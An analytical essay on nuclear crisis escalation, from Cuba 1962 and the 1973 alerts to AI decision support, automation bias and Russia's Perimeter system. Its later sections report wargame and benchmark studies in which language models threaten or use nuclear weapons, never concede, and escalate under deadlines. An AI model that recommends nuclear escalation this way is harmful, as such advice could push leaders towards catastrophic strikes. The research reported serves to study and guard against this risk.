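The highest alert came in October 1962, after American spy planes found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October, and American forces went to DEFCON 3. The Soviet government publicly raised its own forces' readiness the next day. At 10 a.m. on 24 October, as the blockade took effect, General Thomas Power moved the Strategic Air Command to DEFCON 2, one step short of war, for the only time in its history (Sherwin, 2020, *Gambling with armageddon*). Bombers flew to civilian airfields, and about an eighth of the B-52 fleet stayed in the air around the clock.

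The timing suggests that this sequence was not a loop, though it resembles one. The United States moved to DEFCON 2 on the blockade's timetable, and there is little sign that it did so because of the Soviet alert. Burr and Kimball (2022) note in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* that the Soviet Union never raised its alert as high as the United States did. It may have had little to gain from doing so. It had at most a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States, and they took hours to prepare, so a higher alert would have added little protection and frightened the Americans further.

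The warning system produced the kind of coincidence that worried Bracken. A Soviet satellite exploded in orbit on 24 October. The astronomer Bernard Lovell later said that the United States mistook the explosion for a massive missile attack, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, but the warning centre's logs for those days remain classified. The next night, according to Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder and raised the alarm for sabotage. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the warning sound as an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer stopped them on the runway.

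Both leaders became more frightened, but their fear pushed them towards a settlement. Khrushchev told the Czechoslovak leader on 30 October that "this time we really were on the verge of war", according to minutes in the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @60* (2022). By then he had agreed to remove the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Burr and Kimball argue that both men settled because accidents or miscalculation might otherwise have started a war neither wanted. Officials also tried to slow events down. Notes and diaries published by the National Security Archive (2012) show senior Pentagon civilians working around the clock to keep military operations from causing an accidental clash.

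A government that grows more frightened but still believes war is avoidable may alarm the other side, but it can also make an offer. The feedback model leaves out the offer. In the model, a more frightened government always does something to alarm the other side.

### The Middle East war of 1973

The alerts of October 1973 come closer to a loop in which each side's warning system reacts to the other's. Egypt and Syria, which the Soviet Union armed, attacked Israel that month. In the first week after the attack, Washington discovered that the Soviet Union had put seven airborne divisions on alert, according to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office.

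Israel may have been the first to put nuclear forces on alert. *Multipolar Nuclear Dynamics in the Middle East* (2008) says Israel did so from 18 to 20 October 1973, after it concluded that the Soviets were preparing Scud missiles in Egypt for combat and suspected that they had nuclear warheads. In this account, the Scuds were there for routine training. The news agency JTA reports that declassified CIA papers also link the later American alert to intelligence that the Soviet Union was shipping nuclear weapons to Egypt.

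On 24 October, with an Egyptian army surrounded and a ceasefire breaking down, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev proposed that the superpowers send troops together and warned that Moscow might otherwise act alone. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and other senior officials met that night without President Nixon and ordered DEFCON 3 at about 11:30 p.m. to shock Moscow into dropping any plan to intervene. Burr and Kimball consider Brezhnev's threat a bluff and the American response an overreaction. A summary of newer research in Russia Matters' *Brezhnev and Nixon* attributes the Soviet behaviour to "bad crisis management".

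Soviet intelligence reported the alert within hours, and the Politburo began an emergency meeting about five hours after the American decision. A Foreign Ministry official who attended described the meeting 20 years later in The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept*. Andropov, who already headed the KGB, said that "we should have responded to mobilization with mobilization". The defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to call up 50,000 to 70,000 men and send troops to the Golan Heights. Then Brezhnev asked, "What about not giving any response", and most of his colleagues welcomed the idea, so he sent Nixon a calm reply.

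In the model's terms, Brezhnev set the Soviet k to zero. The official gives two practical reasons: the army was unprepared, and a large peace congress was about to open in Moscow. But in the discussion he records, the Politburo also didn't take the alert as a sign of attack. Premier Alexei Kosygin told the meeting that the United States would not start a war, and Brezhnev thought Nixon had become too nervous. Because they had a political explanation for the alert, they learned little from it about whether the United States planned to attack.

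A document from the time provides some support for recollections written two decades later. In *Personal Letter from the Head of the KGB, Yurii Andropov*, written to Brezhnev five days after the alert, Andropov (1973) attributed American conduct to delaying tactics and Nixon's troubles over Watergate, and didn't mention preparations for a nuclear attack. The omission is only modest evidence, because he was writing mainly to persuade an exhausted Brezhnev to work less.

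In 1973, Soviet alerts and movements helped provoke an American alert. The Soviets did not respond with another alert of their own because Soviet leaders, who had several hours to talk, decided that the American one was a political signal. During Able Archer 83, an American general similarly kept one side's alert from triggering the other's by declining to raise readiness.

An alert outside a crisis seems to provoke even less reaction. In October 1969, Nixon secretly raised the readiness of American nuclear forces to make Moscow press North Vietnam for concessions. Nuclear-armed bombers flew 18-hour missions over northern Alaska, but Moscow did not help. Burr and Kimball suggest that Soviet leaders may have found the alert pointless or not credible, since the two countries had no quarrel serious enough to explain it.

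### A fictional loop with AI on both sides

James Johnson describes feedback between two sides' systems as the third danger of "synthetic foresight". In his fictional example, set in the Taiwan Strait in 2028, an American system called Starfire gives an 82 percent chance that China will fire missiles at Guam or Okinawa within 96 hours. Officers suggest that China may be holding a drill or sending a signal, but the admiral in charge fears another Pearl Harbor. American forces raise their alert and disperse nuclear-capable aircraft. A Chinese system then puts the chance of an American strike within 48 hours at 91 percent. China mobilises its missile brigades, and Starfire's estimate rises to 95 percent.

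The error is in the last step. Chinese brigades would probably move after an American dispersal whether or not China had planned to attack. If they would move 95 percent of the time when China was planning an attack and 85 percent of the time when it was not, their movement should raise the estimated probability of an attack from 82 percent to only 84 percent. A rise to 95 percent makes sense only if the brigades are about four times as likely to move when China is planning an attack as when it is not, and that assumption ignores the effect of the American dispersal.

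Like Johnson's Indian story, this one is not evidence of how real commanders would behave, and the Politburo of 1973 ignored a similar prompt. Johnson also mentions reports that analytic tools helped clarify activity at Pakistani bases during a recent crisis with India, reducing the chance that anyone would mistake routine movements for nuclear preparations. Using a tool this way would lower k.

### Faster conventional war and less time for nuclear judgement

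In a June 2025 analysis for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer argued that AI can also speed up the loop of reactions between two sides without being used in nuclear systems. Armed forces use decision-support systems to find targets and choose responses faster in conventional war. When both sides do so, political leaders have less time to work out what the fighting means before it changes again.

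Suppose a staff needs two hours to establish what an enemy strike hit and why. If a strike lands every three hours, leaders can understand each one before the next. If software lets the enemy deliver ten an hour, 20 will have landed before the first assessment is ready. Leaders then have less time to judge whether a conventional war is turning into an attack on their nuclear forces, even though a nuclear missile, once launched, takes as long as ever to arrive.

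That judgement is hard because many systems are used for both conventional and nuclear war, which specialists call entanglement. American early-warning satellites detect both conventional and nuclear missiles, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire either. SIPRI gives the example of an AI-assisted cyberattack on a space system that supports both kinds of forces. The attacker might want only to hinder conventional operations, but the victim could respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. Software that tries to predict intentions may not help, because Chernavskikh and Palayer think AI is much better at making sense of data than at inferring what an adversary has decided to do.

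The danger of two sides' warning systems reacting to each other is probably greatest for states that keep missiles ready to launch on warning, such as Russia and the United States. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, so they would need longer to act on a mistake.

Chernavskikh and Palayer describe what could happen but don't measure how much time AI removes. The war in Ukraine offers a partial test. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar, all part of Russia's nuclear forces, and Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons, though in 2024 it revised its nuclear doctrine to list drones among the aerospace attacks that might justify nuclear use. The test is only partial because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders had no reason to think the drone attacks were preparing for a nuclear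 first strike. They could not be as sure if the same radar stopped working during a war with the United States.

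## What experiments show about people and language models under time pressure

In October 1973, Brezhnev's colleagues discussed an American nuclear alert for hours before deciding not to respond. Leaders in a future crisis may have less time, and they will probably also have a computer's assessment to consider. Researchers have studied how people treat such advice and how language models behave when they play the leader, but have done much less work on the two together.

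### Who trusts a machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when its record justifies relying on it.

Either error can distort a leader's decision about whether to wait. If an assistant estimates a 90 percent chance that an attack is coming, a leader who accepts that estimate could still gain by waiting an hour for decisive information, as in the earlier example, but one who treats the attack as certain has no reason to wait. A leader who distrusts machines could also wrongly ignore an accurate report that the radars have detected nothing.

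Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for both errors with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Five of the countries have nuclear weapons (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) and four do not (Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden). The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers. Respondents had to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. The survey described some advisers as highly competent and others as less so.

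How much people relied on the AI depended on how much they knew about the technology. Those with the least experience were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be.

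A president who uses a chatbot for speeches but has never studied how one fails might belong to the over-trusting group. The experiment can't establish that, because its task was identifying aircraft, which is a job for fairly junior personnel. Horowitz and Kahn cite this as a reason for surveying the public instead of officials. Their result therefore applies more directly to the duty officers who sort a warning system's detections than to the president those officers might call. They also point to two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. The crews' established practice was to use the automated settings by default.

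The experiment measured whether people relied on advice, and they did not have to estimate when an attack would come. It also did not test a hypothesis about time pressure, because Horowitz and Kahn thought earlier research had already shown that short deadlines increase automation bias. The task also differed from predicting an attack because an aircraft is already friendly or hostile when someone looks at it, while an adversary may not yet have decided whether to attack.

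### Crisis games with AI advice

In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation in Washington, ran a crisis game about Taiwan in which players had AI advice. Christopher Chivvis and Jennifer Kavanagh described it in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*. The players slowed down to question the advice, which is some evidence that AI doesn't always speed up decisions. But the game was a discussion exercise, not a controlled experiment, and it didn't examine when players expected an attack.

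Over several days, asking how the software reached its conclusion could expose a mistaken assumption. But during a missile warning, asking could use up most of the two or three minutes a president has to weigh the options.

Contrary to the Carnegie result, the conference paper *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026) argues that decision-support systems may push leaders towards aggression by speeding up decisions to use force and creating an illusion of certainty. The argument is theoretical, though the paper also compares alleged uses of AI to select targets in Gaza and Ukraine. Officers who approve many targets a day may well stop questioning the software, but a cabinet facing a single decision about nuclear war has much more reason to question it.

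*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop that ran the same simulated nuclear crisis in three rounds. The European Leadership Network, a group of current and former European officials and experts, held the workshop, and participants included former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. In the first round, groups relied on diplomacy, intelligence updates and discussion. The second round added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. The third kept these and added warnings that marked the points where bias could affect a decision, without recommending what to do.

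Participants tended to take the AI's output as confirmation when it matched what their group already expected, and were more likely to set it aside when it contradicted them. They were still more sceptical of the AI than the ministers in James Johnson's fictional crises were.

Selective trust can raise or lower the pressure to strike, depending on what a leader initially believed. Suppose four reports arrive, two that double the odds of an attack and two that halve them. Together they should leave a leader's estimate unchanged. But a leader who starts at 20 percent would end at 50 percent by counting only the alarming reports, or at about 6 percent by counting only the reassuring ones.

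Several groups in the workshop also imagined that AI tools could become "temporal anchors", meaning that when and how they deliver information would set the pace of a discussion. A dashboard that updates every five minutes might lead a cabinet to feel it must make a decision every five minutes, even if nothing outside has changed. This is the workshop's most relevant idea about timing, but it remains a conjecture. Pogrebna and Paul report what participants said and did not measure how soon anyone expected an attack. They don't give the number of participants or compare the rounds numerically. Every group also played the rounds in the same order, so by the third round participants knew the scenario better in addition to having the warnings.

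*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues, reports on an older wargame with a much larger sample but no AI adviser. The 580 players faced a nuclear crisis in teams, and the researchers varied whether a team had a cyber weapon against the enemy's nuclear command system or a weakness in its own. Fear about their own weakness did not lead teams to rush into using nuclear weapons. Teams that were overconfident in their cyber weapon planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. In this game, belief in a window of opportunity seems to have been more dangerous than belief in a window of vulnerability.

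### Leaders' own biases about time

Leaders also bring their own errors to any advice they receive. In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, McDermott (2026) reviews four biases that she thinks matter for nuclear decisions. The one most directly about time is the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long their own tasks will take. Some experiments suggest that they don't make this mistake about other people's tasks.

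This difference could make a window of opportunity look wider than it is. Suppose a leader thinks his forces need 45 minutes to find and destroy the enemy's mobile launchers, when they really need 90. He correctly expects the launchers to disperse in 60 minutes. He would then think he had 15 minutes to spare, when the strike would actually be 30 minutes too late. McDermott's own example is Vladimir Putin, who expected to win in Ukraine within three days.

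The second bias, overconfidence, leads people to neglect base rates. In a wargame experiment that McDermott and others published in 2006, players who were more overconfident about winning were also more likely to attack. The third bias, the illusion of validity, is too much faith in predictions that fit a coherent story. The psychologist Scott Plous found that people rated nuclear war following a NATO-Soviet conflict as more likely than nuclear war in general. Professional forecasters made the same error when Tversky and Kahneman asked them about Poland.

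The fourth is the prominence effect. When people have to justify a choice, they tend to put security ahead of every other value, however much this harms others. A leader may therefore find a strike easier to defend than waiting. Participants in the European workshop described a similar pressure to act "just in case", because later generations might judge a leader who hesitated more harshly than one who overreacted.

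McDermott expects time pressure to make this worse by pushing people from slow, deliberate thinking towards fast, intuitive judgement. She is most worried about personalist rulers, who face few institutional checks and choose advisers for loyalty. But one of her examples shows that leaders in democracies can also be as selective about human advice as the workshop participants were about AI. In 1980 President Carter grew tired of Secretary of State Cyrus Vance's opposition to a hostage rescue in Iran and held the decisive meetings when Vance was away.

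Most of the research behind these biases concerns ordinary predictions and choices, so it shows how people often err but can't be used to predict how a particular leader will behave in a nuclear crisis. Stanislav Petrov had only minutes in 1983 and still reasoned carefully about how many missiles a real attack would involve. McDermott also argues that AI "simply replicates human errors at scale". Researchers can test this claim by putting language models in a simulated crisis.

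### The first tests of language models

This research builds on two studies from 2024. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put language models in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues, in *Human vs. Machine*, compared models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their responses changed with details of the scenario.

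The models in both studies are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. Neither study isolated the effect of a deadline.

### Three models in 21 nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games in total. On every turn, each model wrote an assessment, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

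The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Each action had a value on a scale from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. To represent accidents, the program sometimes raised a nuclear-level action by one to three steps, and only the side that chose the action knew the increase was unintended.

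Nine games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. This table's win counts exclude the three games in which a model played against itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 187 | 198 |
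| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 183 | 180 |

The average actions are more relevant to nuclear risk than the striking change in win rates. Only GPT-5.2 escalated much more when it faced a deadline, which brought it to about the level that Claude and Gemini showed with or without one. Claude's win rate fell largely because it lost all three games against GPT-5.2 that had a deadline, after winning all three that had none.

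Payne also reports how far each model went in its 14 appearances, counting both sides when a model played itself.

| Highest level reached or passed | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached the level of limited nuclear use in 17 percent of its open-ended appearances and in all of its appearances with a deadline. It reached all-out war twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a lower choice. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

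At least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use in 95 percent of the games, and Payne concludes that the taboo on nuclear weapons did little to restrain the models. That figure probably overstates how often the models used nuclear weapons, because his scale ranks a threat to destroy cities (850) above a limited nuclear strike (450). A model that only made the threat therefore counts as having passed the level of nuclear use. Payne notes three cases in which a model made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

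No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. Payne suggests that training may have made conceding harder to learn than escalating, or that the models treated every concession as a disaster for their reputation. A simpler explanation is that, under the rules, a side lost territory if it chose a milder action than its opponent. The rules also did not allow a settlement like the exchange of concessions that ended the Cuban missile crisis. A game could end only in victory, surrender, mutual destruction or the expiry of the time limit.

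### How much did the deadline explain?

GPT-5.2's change in nuclear behaviour under deadlines is unlikely to be due to chance. It reached the level of limited nuclear use in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline. If deadlines made no difference and every appearance were independent, a split this uneven would occur less than 1 percent of the time. The win rates are weaker evidence. If GPT-5.2's six wins were distributed at random among its 12 games, all six would fall in deadline games, as they did, about 3 percent of the time. Five of its eight deadline games were also against Gemini, the weakest player overall.

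Payne also changed the scenario along with the deadline, which is the larger problem. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power, while the deadline games were about mineral rights, a feared first strike, the survival of a regime and a military standoff. GPT-5.2 may have reacted to the threat of losing everything as much as to the number of turns left. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two, though he thinks the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to point to the deadline. He mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario in which GPT-5.2 held back when no deadline was enforced. Those would be a cleaner comparison, but he gives no figures for them.

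A deadline that ends a contest also works differently from a warning that missiles are on their way. It makes peace more costly for the side that is behind. Let L be the loss a leader expects if neither side attacks. The threshold for striking first then becomes

(F − L) ÷ (S − L),

where F and S are, as before, the losses from striking first and from being struck first. In the earlier example, an L of 50 lowered the threshold from 80 to 60 percent. An L of 80 lowers it to zero, so a leader who expects peace to be as bad as a war he starts will strike even if he is sure the enemy won't. In one of the deadline games, GPT-5.2 was losing on the last turn and wrote that "there is no future turn to recover". It then used nuclear weapons and won. Under the rules of the game, this was a sensible gamble. It shows that a model can respond strongly to certain defeat, which is a different belief from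 expecting an imminent attack.

The first-strike scenario comes closer to a belief in imminence. Payne's briefing told the models that the enemy might launch within hours, that whoever struck first would probably survive and that failing to act meant certain destruction. It contained all three of the "dangerous ideas" that Davis identified at RAND in 1989. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn, writing that the window for pre-emption was closing. Claude opened one game by returning its forces to their starting positions, writing that the intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it could set off the war it was trying to prevent. The same briefing led to very different decisions, but with so few games, either model might have acted differently another time.

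The models' reasoning about windows of opportunity is weaker evidence than it appears, because the urgency came from their instructions and not from an analysis of the military situation. Payne found such reasoning in all the power-transition games and counts it as support for the theory that rising and declining states feel pressure to act. But when Claude argued that it had to act at once, it cited the scenario's statement that "this opportunity may not come again".

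The deadlines also exposed a weakness in the models' forecasts. Claude's predictions were the most accurate overall, with an average error of 85 points on the scale. Yet on the second-to-last turn of one game, when Claude had almost won, it interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's repeated bluffs might hide preparations for a real strike, but still predicted restraint. In a real crisis, an adviser that learns from a run of quiet days can miss a danger concentrated at the end of an ultimatum, which would leave leaders too calm.

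Newer models have replaced all three that Payne tested, so his figures may no longer describe the systems a government would use. His results are still a good reason to test any such system with and without a deadline, because GPT-5.2 would have looked restrained if he had run only the open-ended games.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used far more data and a much simpler task. It tested eight models on recommending an action in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Varying the countries and wording produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

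The models recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of these answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, and the combined rate for threats and use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. The results on nuclear use look much less alarming than Payne's, even though GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 played a leader who could win or lose over many turns, while in the benchmark it was an adviser answering one question with no score at stake. A government that tested a model only with single questions could therefore miss how it behaves in a long contest.

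Jensen and colleagues put pressure on language models without varying deadlines, by telling them that the country's survival was at stake and that some officials favoured a strategic nuclear strike. This raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. The two statements always appeared together, so the effect of the threat to survival alone is unknown.

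The choice of country made a larger difference. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine. But an American analyst might ask a model what it would do in North Korea's place and then report the answer as a forecast of what North Korea will do. The analyst's superiors could then raise their estimate of the chance of attack, even though the model's answer was not based on any new evidence of North Korean plans.

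The answers were also unstable. All five runs of the same escalation prompt produced the same answer only 43 percent of the time. In 24 percent of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options each time but found that this had little effect on the choices.

Selective trust could become worse when a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five. A staff officer who expects that answer and asks the question five times has about a 67 percent chance of getting it at least once. If the officer passes on only that answer, the leader will see a clear recommendation and could not know that the model usually gave a different one. If the officer reported all five answers, the leader would see how uncertain the advice was.

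The benchmark had no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether experts would have been more restrained or more consistent. Its fixed list of options also leaves out many things advisers do, such as asking for more information. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it 19 percent of the time. When they did, they often combined the listed options or attached conditions to them.

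### Does the model's reaction reach the leader?

None of the studies of people taking advice included a language model that reacts to deadlines. The models were tested under deadlines or other pressure, but with no human to receive their advice. Jensen and colleagues call for research on how people and models interact, to learn whether a model's tendencies change the final decision.

Nobody has measured how far real leaders would move towards a model's estimate, and the same advice can be almost harmless or very dangerous depending on how far they move. Suppose a leader thinks an attack is 60 percent likely, and a model working to a deadline estimates 95 percent. If the leader moves a fifth of the way towards the model's estimate, the result is 67 percent. If he moves three-fifths of the way, it is 81 percent, just above the 80 percent threshold for striking first in the earlier example.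 The European workshop suggests that how far leaders move would depend on what they already believed.

An experiment could directly test whether putting a language model under a deadline changes the beliefs of the people it advises. Researchers would give all participants the same ambiguous evidence of an enemy's preparations and the same amount of time to study it. All participants would also receive written advice from a language model, but only half would get advice from a model that had worked to a deadline. Participants would then estimate the chance of an attack within an hour and within a week, say whether any concession could prevent it, and judge how long they could safely wait. These answers would measure beliefs about imminence, inevitability and the window for action separately, whereas earlier studies recorded only trust or choices.

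If people's estimates typically vary by about 25 percentage points, roughly 200 participants would usually be enough to detect an average difference of 10 points between the two groups. Horowitz and Kahn recruited 45 times as many people, but they could draw on the general public. It would be much harder to recruit 200 officials who might advise a leader in a nuclear crisis.

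## Comparison with autonomous weapons and automated launch

Much of the public debate about military AI has concentrated on machines that fire, because nobody can overrule a machine that has already fired, whereas a president can reject a bad estimate from a language model. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, describe a "prevailing preoccupation" with AI used in fighting wars, especially autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets. They argue that AI that informs the decision to start a war has had too little attention. Neglect is a good reason to study this use of AI, but it isn't evidence that this use is more dangerous than AI used in fighting.

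### Three routes to nuclear use

Decision support leaves the decision to a person. Once someone activates it, a non-nuclear autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Automated launch lets a machine order or carry out a nuclear launch without a new human decision. The same software could serve all three. For example, a program that recognises missile launchers in satellite images could mark them on an analyst's map, steer a drone towards them or trigger a nuclear strike.

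Decision support can lead to nuclear use, even when no machine fires a weapon on its own, by making a leader believe that time is short. Suppose a forecast wrongly puts the chance of an enemy attack at 85 percent, and a tracking tool wrongly shows that the enemy's launchers will leave their garrisons at dawn. A president who would strike at 80 percent could order the attack that night with everyone following procedure.

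Autonomous weapons can start a fight that nobody ordered. Erskine and Miller give the example of clashes between autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles. Suppose two navies send such vehicles into the same strait. One vehicle mistakes another for a torpedo and destroys it, and the rest begin attacking each other. By the time officers regain control, one country has lost the underwater sensors that protect its missile submarines. Its leader has to decide whether the loss was an accident or the start of an attack on the nuclear force.

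Autonomous weapons could also strike nuclear-related sites directly. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Daryl Kimball (2026) warns that such strikes could prompt nuclear retaliation, and says that India attacked nuclear-related sites during its 2025 war with Pakistan. Indian missiles hit an air base close to the headquarters of Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division that May, and the two countries agreed to a ceasefire the same day. There is no public evidence that an autonomous weapon chose the target. The case is better evidence that a nuclear-armed state can be hit this way without retaliating with nuclear weapons than that autonomy makes such strikes more likely.

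With automated launch, a false signal could be enough to start a nuclear attack. Suppose a government has switched on a system that fires missiles if its sensors detect nuclear explosions and it loses contact with the leadership. If a huge blast at an ammunition depot triggered the sensors and cut the communication cables, the system would launch the missiles while the country's leaders were alive and trying to telephone.

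RAND has examined similar routes with fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to its possible causes. Its three scenarios are a false alarm from a warning system, the escalation of a conventional conflict near Russia, and a false indication of attack in Russia's "Dead Hand" system.

Unless launch were automated, a leader would still have to decide to use nuclear weapons before the naval clash became a nuclear war. That leader would probably read a software-assisted estimate of the other side's intentions, so decision support could either calm the crisis or make it worse.

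| | Decision support | Conventional autonomous weapons | Automated launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on nuclear use? | The leader, using what the software supplies | The leader, perhaps after a clash that nobody ordered | A machine, or a small crew following preset conditions |
| How fast does harm follow an error? | Minutes in a missile alarm, up to months for a forecast | Seconds for the first strike, probably hours or days for any nuclear use | Minutes to launch, then up to about half an hour to impact |
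| Is the error visible? | Often not, because a wrong estimate looks like a right one | Usually, because the weapon hits something, though the cause may be unclear | Perhaps not until the missiles have left |
| Can a person stop it? | Yes, until the order goes out | Sometimes, and leaders can still refuse to escalate | Only if the design includes a human step or a way to cancel |
| How widely do states use it? | Widely, and increasingly with AI | A growing number of armed forces | One known system, at least partly automated, in Russia |
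| Which rules apply? | International law on the use of force, with few rules for the software itself | The law of armed conflict and national weapons policies | National laws and pledges to keep humans in control |

Like the 2024 pledge between China and the United States, their newest one does little to restrict decision support. After a summit in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A president could still order a strike because of a faulty forecast without breaking the agreement. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

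### Perimeter and the pressure to launch early

Automation can also give leaders a reason to wait. David Hoffman told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders in the late 1970s began to fear "decapitation", a strike that would kill them before they could respond. That fear was a reason to launch on warning, but Perimeter offered a way to retaliate later.

*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) gave an early public account of how it worked, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it.

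1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a radio station part of the codes that unlock the missiles, which lets the station operate on its own.
2. Instruments at the station check for nuclear explosions nearby and for a break in communications with the General Staff.
3. If both occur, the equipment assembles a launch order and transmits it to special rockets as far as 600 miles away.
4. Those rockets take off and, during a flight of about 30 minutes, broadcast the order to missiles in silos and on trucks, which fire without any action by their local crews.

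American intelligence tracked a test on 13 November 1984 but did not at first recognise it. A communications rocket launched from the Kapustin Yar test site relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which took off 40 minutes after the rocket and flew to Kamchatka.

*Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009), a magazine article based partly on interviews with the former Soviet colonel Valery Yarynich, says this arrangement gave Soviet leaders more time. If radar picked up an ominous but unclear signal, they could switch Perimeter on and wait. If the alarm was false, no warheads would explode and the system would stand down. Another Russian source in the article, as quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads".

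The earlier arithmetic shows how large the effect might be. Suppose that launching on a false alarm means a loss of 80, and that failing to launch before a real attack lands adds a loss of 20, because nobody would be left to order retaliation. Launching then makes sense only if a leader is more than 80 percent confident that the attack is real. If Perimeter cut the added loss from waiting to 5, the threshold would rise to 80 ÷ 85, or about 94 percent. In the earlier sensor example, an alarm on a day with a 1 percent risk of attack was 91 percent likely to be real, so a leader who received it would wait if Perimeter were in place but launch if it were not.

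But Perimeter's ability to transmit an order did not protect the missiles that had to carry it out. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, told an interviewer that the system still works and has been improved, but that "we will have little left" to launch by the time it operates. Warrior Maven's *This might be Russia's scariest doomsday weapon*, which quotes him, says it is unclear what he meant by "improved". If waiting still added a loss of 15 because the silo missiles would be lost, the threshold would be only 84 percent, and the leader with the 91 percent alarm would launch after all.

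Soviet leaders may not have trusted any such system enough to wait. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, said in 1993, according to interview notes published by Hines and colleagues, that the basic Soviet posture was pre-emption. He explained that knowledgeable leaders doubted that their communications, launch systems and missiles could survive an attack and respond effectively. Such leaders would probably have doubted Perimeter too. No known record describes a leader holding back because of it, so the claim that it had a calming effect is plausible but rests on the accounts of some people who knew the system.

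Specialists also dispute how automatic it was. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that machines did everything else. The Independent reported in 1993 that other specialists generally thought his theory unlikely but by no means impossible. Surikov said his staff had designed a trigger with seismic, light and radiation sensors. He said Marshal Akhromeyev rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, and it "was never realized". The interviewer noted, however, that Korobushin had earlier told him the system existed.

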